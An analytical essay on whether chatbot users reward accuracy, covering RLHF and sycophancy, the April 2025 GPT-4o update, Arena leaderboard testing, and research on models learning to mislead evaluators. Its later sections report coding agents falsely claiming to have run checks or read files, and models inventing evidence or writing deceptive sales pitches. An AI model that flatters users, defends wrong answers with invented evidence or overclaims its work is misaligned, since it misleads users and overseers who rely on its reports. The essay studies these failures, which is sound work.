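Chatbots' errors about news might barely affect their market share, even if users cared a great deal about them, because few people use chatbots for news. Only 10% did in a 2026 Reuters Institute survey cited by Advanced Television. People also put some of the blame for these errors on the news source. In BBC research cited by the EBU report, 42% of UK adults said they would trust the original source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors.

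Surveys suggest that people want accuracy but seldom check for it. Anchor Change, a newsletter whose author works with Forum AI, reports a 2026 poll of voters who had used AI for political information or might do so. Of these, 43% named fact-checking as a use, about as many as named summarising. Yet Reeves reports that only 26% of ChatGPT users in an Ipsos study for British publishers said they would click at least one media link in an answer. The publishers benefit from those clicks, and users can check answers in other ways, but the figure suggests that many users accept answers without checking them. One voter who used AI to research candidates told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), "It felt easier, but I am not sure that everything was correct."

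These answers help to explain why people use chatbots at all, but not why someone uses ChatGPT instead of Gemini, or would leave either. Asking people directly would help, but what they say can be a poor guide to what they do, as it was for the parents Bursztyn and colleagues studied.

To isolate the effect of accuracy, a developer could give a random half of its users a version that makes fewer false claims but is otherwise as similar as possible in style, speed and features. It could then compare how many people in each half still use the product six months later. A phone maker could similarly measure the effect of defaults by installing different chatbots on randomly chosen phones. If the more accurate version kept no more users, the developer would still have to find out whether people had failed to notice the difference or had noticed and stayed anyway.

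## How user approval shapes the next model

A developer can train its next model on users' preferences. Those preferences then affect the new model's answers to everyone, including people who never gave feedback.

Developers usually train language models on people's preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they will choose. The reward model can then score any answer without a person judging each one. During training, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Once the new model is in use, people judge its answers too, and the developer can train the next reward model on those judgments.

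Most reward models apply the Bradley-Terry formula to single answers instead of whole models. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, then

$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)$$

If an answer wins 60% of its votes against another, the reward model should score it ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher. The reward model learns what people value only from these votes, so an error that no voter notices does not lower an answer's score.

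### Style against accuracy in a simple reward

Suppose that the reward has just two parts, style and the accuracy that raters notice:

$$R = s + d\,a$$

Here $s$ is the quality of the style, $a$ is accuracy, and $d$ is the share of errors that raters notice. A developer puts effort $x$ into style and $y$ into accuracy. Returns diminish, so that $s=\sqrt{x}$ and $a=\sqrt{y/c}$, where $c$ is how many times more effort accuracy takes for the same improvement. The reward is then highest when

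$$\frac{y}{x} = \frac{d^2}{c}$$

| Share of errors that raters notice | Effort spent on accuracy if it costs the same as style | Effort spent on accuracy if it costs four times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 20% |
| 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 25% | 6% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.2% |

The square in the formula comes from the invented square roots, and other assumptions would give other numbers. But effort generally goes to whichever part takes less work to improve and is easier for raters to see. Training produces a similar trade-off automatically, because it changes whatever raises the score fastest.

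Accuracy improves slowly in this example and never falls. That would fit Arena's audit, in which most developers' models gained votes without becoming steadily more factual. Accuracy falls if a behavior that pleases raters also causes errors, and the best-documented case is agreeing with the user.

### When training increases sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. For example, a tenant might write, "I think the notice period is 60 days, but I'm not sure", when it is actually 90 days. A sycophantic model would confirm the 60 days.

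Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes such answers more common. Developers usually reward high scores but penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the trained model gives answer $y$ with probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\beta$ is the strength of the training. If every answer that agrees with the tenant scores $\Delta$ more than every correction, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{\beta\Delta}$. With $\beta\Delta = 1$, a model that used to agree 20% of the time now agrees 40% of the time. With $\beta\Delta = -1$, it agrees only 8% of the time. A model that knew the law well and agreed just 1% of the time would rise to only 3%.

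The same training can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on whether $\Delta$ is positive or negative, and that depends on the votes. If the reward model can match the votes exactly, $\Delta$ is the average of the log odds that an agreeing answer beats a correction. This average gives great weight to lopsided votes. Suppose that agreeing answers win 56% of the votes in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 5% in the tenth, where the mistake is glaring. They win 51% of all votes, yet corrections still get the higher reward:

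$$0.9\,\ln\frac{0.56}{0.44} + 0.1\,\ln\frac{0.05}{0.95} = -0.08$$

A few errors that almost everyone catches can thus outweigh many that most people miss.

Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common, and the effect grew with the number of answers. On the rest, the same procedure made sycophancy rarer. Across all the questions, a model with full RLHF training was more sycophantic than the version before that training.

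People may reward agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared mistakes contribute to this, the problem should be worst when the person who asked the question also judges the answers, as Arena's voters do.

### Whether voters prefer agreement

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured directly how far people favour answers that agree with them. They used an AI grader to assess agreement, and on 299 test examples it matched the majority of human labels 92% of the time. Besides votes from Chatbot Arena, they studied HH-RLHF, a dataset in which Anthropic asked crowdworkers to pick the more helpful answer, and Community Alignment, which records the choices of people in five countries and aims to capture diverse values. The table shows how much more often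 the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

| The user's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Factual, valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Moral or interpersonal, contested | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Moral or interpersonal, invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

On Arena, the two answers were equally agreeable in 52% of cases. In the rest, the more agreeable one won 59% of the time. Much of this preference is harmless, since a model should agree with a user who is right. But Arena's voters favoured agreement most strongly in the last row, where the user was wrong. The Community Alignment figures suggest that this preference depends on who is voting and what they think they are judging.

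The researchers did this work at Meta, which trains models on human preferences and so has a stake in the answer. But they also cite a separate study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that preferred answers were more sycophantic in four datasets, again by small margins.

Training can magnify a small preference. If voters chose the answer that agreed with a certain kind of false claim 59% of the time, $\Delta$ would be 0.36. Training at a strength of $\beta = 3$ would then raise a model's rate of endorsing the claim from 20% to 43%.

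### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

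OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the sycophancy came from the clicks.

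Memory may well have contributed. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of seven percentage points across 14 models.

OpenAI's standard tests of the update looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update based on the users' response. That response was not an independent check, because a model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well in a test that counts thumbs-ups, whether or not its answers have improved.

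After two days of monitoring use of the update and feedback on it, OpenAI concluded that something was wrong. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to give more weight to its expert testers. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try new versions early. The change most relevant to factuality was a commitment to block a launch over hallucination, deception or unreliability, even if users liked the model in A/B tests. Until then, OpenAI had mostly used its hallucination tests to track progress. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, went further and called it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all.

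Users' approval helped make the product sycophantic, but their reactions also helped get the sycophancy removed within days, because they could see the flattery in the tone of the replies. If the model had instead begun to get notice periods wrong, users would have had much more trouble detecting it.

### Training that makes errors harder to spot

The earlier examples treated the share of errors that users detect as fixed, but training on approval can lower it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using models that were small even for the time and are now old.

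Wen and colleagues trained a model to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, choose one of two answers to a question about it, and argue for its choice. They trained it with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. Then 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct. They could read the passage and earned twice as much for a correct decision.

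After the model was trained, evaluators accepted its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, although it was hardly more accurate. Wen and colleagues found that on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted its answers 70.2% of the time, up from 46.7%, so the rise doesn't just mean that the questions it still got wrong were harder. The trained model had become better at defending wrong answers. It cherry-picked or invented evidence and made arguments that were consistent but untrue.

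The share of wrong answers that people caught therefore fell from 53% to 30%. In the earlier example, two models each make five claims per answer. One gets 8% of its claims wrong and the other 15%, and the less accurate model wins 55% of the votes decided by style. The same drop in the share of wrong answers caught would cut the more accurate model's share of all votes from 54% to 51%.

Wen and colleagues also trained a second model to write programs. To imitate hurried reviewers, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. Evaluators with ten minutes per program then misjudged 45.7% of the model's programs, up from 31.3% before the training. The trained model's programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for.

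A developer that also rewards correctness might avoid the problem. The evaluators had little time, but few chatbot users spend even three minutes checking an answer, and they don't get paid for being right.

### Llama 4 Maverick and private testing

Developers can also use votes without training on them, by building several versions of a model and releasing the one voters like best. When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its announcement, quoted on software developer Simon Willison's blog, advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second on Arena. The standard version, which Arena added a few days later, ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

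Arena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the experimental version to suit human preferences. Style control lowered that version only from second to fifth, so the length and formatting of its answers probably explain just part of its advantage. Its enthusiastic tone, which style control doesn't measure, may have helped too. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained its models on test questions. In January 2026, The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, had admitted that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

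Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4, and Google privately tested ten between January and March 2025, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). Developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they dropped. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with these companies and began the study after its own experience on Arena.

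Picking the best of many scores gives a flattering result even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose that chance alone scatters their scores around the true value with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is about what 1,200 votes each would produce. The best score then lands this far above the average:

| Variants tested | Expected lead of the best score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
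| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

An extra 20 points would have brought the fifth-placed model in November 2026 level with the first.

In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found that the gain from testing 20 variants was about 50 points. Arena replied that they had chosen the amount of scatter in scores arbitrarily, and that its own analysis showed a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The results imply a scatter of about 27 points in the simulation and about 5 in Arena's analysis. Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model to Arena twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena correctly pointed out that the margins of error overlap, but a developer that could publish only the higher score would still benefit from chance.

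Scores can realistically vary more widely if the variants really differ. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of another model that had both done well in internal tests, and the versions scored 1,059 and 1,097. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned note that appears to come from Arena, distinguishes luck from real differences between variants. A lucky score falls as new votes come in, while a variant that voters truly prefer keeps its lead. The note argues that finding such a variant is part of a benchmark's purpose.

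Selecting a variant for its real appeal to voters affects factuality more than selecting one that scored well by luck. The best of 27 variants will be about two standard deviations above average in its appeal to voters. If appeal and factuality have a correlation of 0.2 among the variants, the winner will on average be 0.4 standard deviations more factual than average, and if the correlation is −0.2, it will be 0.4 less factual. Arena's audit found a weak positive correlation among released models, but the correlation among variants of one model may be different, because they share most of their knowledge and may differ mainly in style and caution. Arena could measure it by fact-checking private variants as well.

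### Who gets the data

Arena's conversations are useful training material for developers. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. Arena objected that open models of all kinds made up 40.9%, which is close to the 38.6% total of the last two figures.

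Singh and colleagues tested the effect of Arena data by training versions of a model with different amounts of it. Raising its share of the training material from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena-style prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little for other tasks. Arena replied that the result doesn't show what would happen with real voters, because ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge. The experiment still suggests that a model can get much better at what Arena's users ask for without improving much elsewhere.

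Arena also changed its rules in ways that would make a repeat of the Maverick episode harder. By April 2026, a score from votes on an unreleased model stayed preliminary until the released model had collected enough new votes. A developer that previewed a model publicly on Arena had to confirm in writing that it would release the identical model, and Arena would remove the model from the ranking if the released version differed.

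Arena still lets developers test several variants and still gives them conversation data from tests of unreleased models. In a statement that The Decoder quoted in 2025, Arena said it was "a positive thing" if testing and data help models suit the preferences of millions of people. That is true to the extent that those preferences reflect quality, but they are a weak guide to factuality.

### Models that compete for simulated buyers

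El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether competition for an audience makes models less truthful. "Moloch's bargain" is their name for competitive success that sacrifices good behaviour. In the best-known part of the study, a model wrote two sales pitches for a real product, based on its Amazon description. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty buyers with different personalities, who each chose between the pitches and explained why. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitches that most buyers preferred. One version of the training also used the buyers' reasons.

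They summarised the result as 6.3% more sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. The two figures both concern Meta's Llama 3.1 8B but come from different versions of the training:

| Model and training | Share of sales against the untrained model | Pitches that misrepresent the product, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, winning pitches only | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and reasons | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
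| Qwen, winning pitches only | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and reasons | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |

The 14.0% increase is a rise from 2.28% to 2.60%, about three more pitches per thousand. An AI judge assessed the pitches, and its three readings for the untrained Llama ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%, so the increase could be partly noise. Qwen's misrepresentations grew more but brought in almost no extra sales, which doesn't fit the idea of trading honesty for sales. One trained model's pitch claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention.

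The effects on social media posts were larger, but they went in opposite directions for Qwen and Llama. As Qwen's engagement grew, the share of its posts with false content rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama's engagement also grew, but its share fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Competition for an audience can therefore make a model either more or less truthful, even when the audience and the task are the same.

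All the audiences that trained these models were simulated. El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions from Llama before and after training, and people preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This confirms that the training improved the model's appeal to people, but it doesn't show that false claims were the reason or that real buyers would have rewarded those claims. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize made-up claims.

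### Rewards that include checked facts

Developers can add a term to the reward that doesn't depend on what users notice. Suppose the developer in the two-part example gives a quarter of the total weight to an automatic fact-checker that catches 80% of errors, while raters notice 10%. If accuracy and style are equally hard to improve, the best share of effort to spend on accuracy rises from 1% to 12%. If the fact-checker gets half the weight, that share rises to 45%.

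Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the simple case above, a penalty equal to $\Delta$ would cancel the advantage of agreement, so training would no longer make sycophancy more common. It would also change the rest of the model's behaviour as little as possible. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a penalty on agreement reduced sycophancy. But the developer needs software that can detect, during training, that the tenant is wrong about the 60 days and that the model has endorsed the mistake.

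An AI judge's instructions can also favour agreement, so replacing human raters with AI judges does not solve the problem by itself. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage agreement, such as empathy and social harmony, and wrote them into a judge's grading criteria. A small model trained with criteria that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than one trained with criteria that played them down. Randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

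A fact-checker's mistakes also matter more in training than in a ranking. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the programs passed the tests that earned the reward but failed harder ones. A model trained against a fact-checker could likewise learn to make the kinds of false claims the checker accepts. This risk is smallest in mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or a thorough set of tests can show whether an answer is right. It is larger for a question about tenancy law, where the checker has to find the right source and read it correctly.

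## When users do select for accuracy

Both users and software can check programs more reliably than they can check legal advice. Someone who asks a chatbot for a web page can open it and click the buttons. According to Sacra, an investment research firm, people who vote in Arena's code section see both apps or websites running before they choose. A page whose "Submit" button does nothing will probably lose if the voter tries the button, however elegant the page looks.

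### Agents whose failures show

AI agents carry out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, and this gives users more to react to than a single answer. In June 2026 Arena launched a ranking of agents that does not use preference votes. It assigns a model at random to each session in its Agent Mode, where people bring their own work, and records how the session goes. The first version used five signals: whether the user marked the task as a success, whether praise outnumbered complaints, whether the agent carried out corrections, how quickly it recovered from a failed command, and whether it tried to use tools that don't exist. A model's score on a signal is

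$$\tau_m = E[Y \mid m] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m'} E[Y \mid m']$$

where $Y$ is the outcome of a session and $M$ the number of models. The score measures how much better sessions go with model $m$ than with a model picked at random. Random assignment means that no model can look good because its users bring it easier tasks.

Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) applies signals of this kind to 1,064,228 coding sessions with 69 models. On 22 November, OpenAI had six of the top fifteen places in the index but none in the Text Arena. OpenAI was also the only developer whose flagship models became steadily more factual in Arena's July audit. Perhaps careful models do better when mistakes are easier to notice. But coding takes different skills from chat, so the contrast could just mean that OpenAI's models are better at code.

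Arena has had to correct how it counts even visible failures. Until 30 September its score for steerability looked only at what an agent did after a user had corrected it. Suppose that two agents each take 100 turns:

| | Turns right the first time | Mistakes fixed after a correction | Old score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 95 | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Agent B | 70 | 24 of 30 | 80% |

Agent B makes six times as many mistakes as Agent A but gets the higher score. Arena now looks at every turn it can judge, so A gets credit for the 95 turns. In October it also replaced the score for recovering from failed commands, because the old rules counted some correct tests as failures and missed some real errors.

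Such mistakes can reorder a ranking without anyone noticing. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examines an airline customer service benchmark on which a general-purpose agent scored 13 points below a specialised one on tasks involving the database. The general agent often ended its conversations in a way that didn't trigger the grading software, so the software scored only about half of its attempts and recorded the rest as failures. The gap closed when the remaining attempts were graded.

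### Work that agents only claim to have done

Users must also often rely on an agent's own report of what it did. They can see that a program runs, but not that the agent skipped the tests it says it ran. Arena launched its Alignment Index in October to measure such failures, comparing 27 models across 90,000 sessions. The index covers false attribution and deceptive completion, as well as unauthorised actions. Arena found that even leading models sometimes claimed to have run checks they hadn't.

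False reports are common when an agent has a lot to read. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 leading agents to review collections of code or documents and compared their final reports with records of what they had opened. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened. In about four out of five of those runs (more than half of all runs), it didn't tell the user, and often it claimed to have read everything. Runs with such overclaims missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs in which the agent opened every file.

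Users can't penalise an overclaim through praise or complaints if they never discover it. Arena's Alignment Index and Coding Index agree only in part. In October, Arena named GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 as among the best on the Alignment Index. In the November Coding Index, Claude Opus 5.5 was second, GPT-6.1 Sol thirteenth and Grok 4.7 outside the top fifteen, though several of the models above them were newer. Arena also found that alignment had improved from one generation of models to the next, so agents have become more useful and more honest at the same time. Developers may have trained for both, so this doesn't show that users' choices made agents more honest.

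### Votes for answers that contain the needed facts

Votes on written answers also depend on substance. Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, analyzed 5,103 of about 7,000 battles released from Arena's Search Arena, keeping only those in which each model replied once. For each battle, they gave GPT-4.1 the question, both answers and passages from web pages the competing models had found. GPT-4.1 then listed the facts, or "nuggets", that a good answer should contain, about 12 per question, and marked which ones each answer included. Answers that covered more nuggets scored higher.

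The answer voters chose had the clearly higher nugget score in 54.7% of the battles Model A won and 52.5% of those Model B won. Many of the other battles were ties on nuggets. When the scores did differ clearly, voters seem to have preferred the higher-scoring answer about seven times in ten, judging by the disagreement rates that Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues report for each language. Agreement between votes and nugget scores was highest on questions that depended heavily on knowledge.

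Seeing two answers side by side probably helps users notice missing facts that they didn't already know. A tenant who reads only one answer about notice periods may not realise that it leaves out the exceptions, but will notice if a second answer includes them.

It does much less to expose a false statement, and the nugget score doesn't measure false statements at all. Two answers that both contain everything the tenant needs get the same score even if one adds three false statements. A false statement could even raise an answer's score, because GPT-4.1 drew nuggets from the models' own answers as well as from the web. When Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues repeated the analysis without the web pages, and so without any outside evidence of what was true, the score's agreement with voters barely changed (54.8% and 52.4%). Longer answers also have room for more nuggets, so part of the agreement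 may come from the familiar preference for length.

### RSI Arena

Newer models tend to be better at everything, which makes it hard to tell from the public leaderboard what voters are rewarding. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, avoided this problem by having ten AI models each train a chatbot from the same unfinished Nvidia model, over six days in September and October. Visitors to a conference and a website then compared the ten chatbots in blind battles. For each benchmark $b$, the researchers measured how much of the distance to Nvidia's own finished version a chatbot $m$ had covered:

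$$g_b(m) = 100\cdot\frac{s_b(m)-s_b(\text{unfinished})}{s_b(\text{finished})-s_b(\text{unfinished})}$$

Here $s_b$ is the score on the benchmark. A chatbot's progress was its median result over 12 benchmarks, and the correlation between progress and human ratings was 0.73. This is some of the better evidence that votes track real ability. With only ten chatbots, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

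The correlation also varied widely between benchmarks. Scores on WildBench, where an AI judge grades ordinary chat answers, had a correlation of 0.95 with the human ratings. Scores on competition mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong, did not track the ratings, and the chatbot with the best score on one such test came eighth of ten with voters. An AI judge may share people's taste in answers, including their preference for longer ones, which won 72% of the decisive votes. The high correlation with WildBench is therefore weak evidence that voters noticed whether answers were accurate. Huang and colleagues also ran AA-Omniscience, but the figure of 0.73 mixes several abilities, so it does not isolate factual recall.

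In a second stage, each of the ten AI models received the votes on its own chatbot and had three more days to improve it. After correction for style, eight of the ten chatbots gained ground on Nvidia's version. Their benchmark scores rose by a median of only two points, and the changes in the two measures showed little correlation (−0.19). The chatbot that gained the most, trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 207 points behind Nvidia's version to 35 behind, while its median answer length grew from 61 tokens to 508. An answer of 61 tokens is only a few sentences, so voters may have had good reason to want more.

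Changes this small are hard to correlate with anything, and ten chatbots are too few to rule out a moderate link. Still, the first stage compared chatbots that differed greatly in ability, while the second looked at what happened after their trainers had seen the votes. Even if votes agree with tests in the first situation, they may not in the second, which is closer to how developers use feedback.

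### Whether voters' rising standards concern accuracy

People might get better at catching false claims as they gain experience with chatbots. Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence on how voters change, because they compared votes on models that stayed the same. These were dated versions that developers had promised not to alter and models whose files anyone can download. Among 14 pairs of these models that people judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose in every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

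A change in who was voting doesn't explain this, because the same voter judging the same pair became harsher by 2.3 percentage points a month. However, Chen and colleagues identify voters by network address, which several people can share. Newcomers in 2024 were also harsher from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023. Having just seen a strong model made no difference, which suggests that people's standards follow the general progress of AI.

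The records contain neither the questions nor the answers, so they can't show what voters had become stricter about. In the theory behind the study, voters become stricter either by demanding more of an answer or by reading it more closely. Only closer reading would expose more false claims, and the votes don't show which happened. If voters had been catching more errors, the more accurate model in each pair should have won a growing share of decisive votes. The stronger model's share stayed level in 2024, which counts against closer reading as the explanation, although the stronger model was not necessarily the more accurate one.

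Stricter voters may also have little influence on the ranking. In RSI Arena, whose ratings follow Arena's method, a vote of "both are bad" counts as half a win for each model. A lawyer who rejects two answers because both give the wrong notice period therefore doesn't directly help a more accurate model overtake the models that wrote them.

### Buyers who can afford to check

A company has more reason to test a chatbot than an individual does. Distinguishing an 8% error rate from a 15% error rate takes about 320 checked claims per model. At five minutes a claim and $50 an hour, testing two models costs about $2,700. In the earlier example of switching costs, the more accurate model was worth an extra $3.50 a month to each user. At that rate, one person would need more than 60 years to recover the cost of the test, while a company with 1,000 users would recover it in less than a month.

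Companies don't always run such tests. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) observes that they use published benchmark scores to decide which coding tools to buy, and argues that many of these scores are untrustworthy. OpenAI released one prominent coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026. Common faults in benchmarks include wrong reference answers and questions that models have already seen in training. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail, with checks for leaked questions and a second score on any cleaner subset. Without one, even a careful company can choose the wrong tool by relying on a bad benchmark.

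Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026. Arena sells these evaluations to developers, who may mainly want to know what voters like, so the revenue is weak evidence of how many buyers test for accuracy.

Arena also compares how models do on "expert" and "general" prompts, and considers the expert ones a good way to tell leading models apart. But asking a difficult question doesn't prove that someone can judge the answer. A housing lawyer and a student could type the same question about an obscure exception to a notice period, and only the lawyer would spot a mistake. SciArena offers better evidence that expertise helps, because it recruited and trained researchers as voters, and they penalised unsupported citations. Arena could get closer to this kind of evidence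 by asking people, before they vote, whether they already knew the answer.

### Whether a careful minority protects everyone else

Careful voters have limited influence on a ranking that counts all votes equally. In the earlier two-model example, the more accurate model loses if voters detect only 10% of errors. If one voter in ten detects every error and the rest still detect 10%, the more accurate model's share of the votes rises by only about one percentage point, to 48.3%. It ties only when a quarter of voters detect every error.

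A minority of users can have more influence through the profit they bring in. Suppose a developer has a million users and could greatly reduce its model's false claims for $3 million a year. If 5% of the users test models, and those users each bring in $100 of profit a year and would all leave without the improvement, it saves $5 million a year and is worth making. The other 950,000 users get a more accurate chatbot without checking anything.

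When some users select for accuracy, the rest benefit only if the improvement is part of what the developer sells to everyone. On Arena's Coding Index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 1,380 at its maximum effort setting, at a median cost of $8.60 per task, and 1,315 at the next setting down, at $4.71. A developer can therefore sell better results to customers who notice the difference and a cheaper setting to the rest. Improvements from training reach everyone because all settings share them, but extra computation on each answer, such as a second check of every claim, benefits only the customers who pay for it.

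The careful minority must also care about the errors that harm other people. A software company tests whether code works, and a model can get better at writing working code without learning anything about tenancy law. Anthropic's models took the first three places on the November Coding Index, yet Claude had given wrong or outdated answers to about a third of voting questions in the October audit.

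Users seem to want very different things from a model. Among 115 active Chatbot Arena users, the correlation between a user's own ranking of models and the overall ranking averaged only 0.04 under the Bradley-Terry model. Taken at face value, this would count against the idea that users select for accuracy. A factual question, such as what the correct notice period is, has the same answer whoever asks it, so voters who rewarded accuracy should tend to agree about models, except where they asked about different subjects.

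But even active users cast few votes relative to the number of models, which makes their individual rankings noisy. Suppose someone casts 50 votes on 30 models, so that each model appears in only three or four battles. The standard error of each rating is then about 190 points. If the models' true ratings have a standard deviation of 80 points, the ranking of a user who agreed perfectly with the public would still correlate with the overall ranking at only about 0.4. The choice of rating method also matters a great deal, since the average correlation for the same 115 users was 0.43 when their ratings came from the Elo system. The 0.04 average is therefore poor evidence that users truly disagree this much.

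### Competition between developers

*Emergent Alignment via Competition*, by Natalie Collina and colleagues, treats competition between developers as a game. Each developer first decides how its model will talk to the user. She then consults the models and takes an action, such as moving out on a particular day, and every developer has some stake in what she does. Competition serves her well if her utility $u$ is close to a weighted mix of theirs:

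$$u \approx \sum_i w_i u_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0$$

Suppose the user ends up worse off than she would be with a perfectly aligned model. Then the weighted mix of the developers' utilities is also lower than it could be, so at least one developer would gain if she were better informed. That developer can make its own model more informative, so the original situation was not stable.

Opposite biases cancel out under this condition, but shared biases do not. Let $a$ be the value to the user of acting on accurate information. If one developer wants $a + b$ because it earns a commission from a certain shop, and another wants $a - b$ because it earns one from a rival shop, an equal mix of the two is $a$. But if one developer wants $a + e$ and the other $a + 2e$, where $e$ is the user's enjoyment of flattery, every mix with positive weights contains at least as much $e$ as $a$. Developers that compete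 for the same votes share an interest in long, confident and agreeable answers, so adding more developers need not help.

The theory also requires a lot of the user. In its strongest form, she must reason perfectly and understand how each developer has set up its model. A second version lets her make mistakes, as long as she chooses better actions more often than worse ones. In a third, she picks a single model after an evaluation period, which is closest to how people choose a chatbot. The evaluation must then show how well each model serves her, but for claims she can't check, it shows only how well each model seems to. A reputation built on such trials has the same weakness.

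The theory also assumes that developers care about what the user does, but in practice a developer that relies on subscription revenue cares mainly about whether she keeps subscribing. If she never discovers that she moved out 30 days early, the developer loses nothing from her mistake.

Finally, even a perfectly aligned model can be wrong. If every model has learned the 60-day notice period from the same outdated web page, the tenant will move out too early even if all the developers want her to have the right date.
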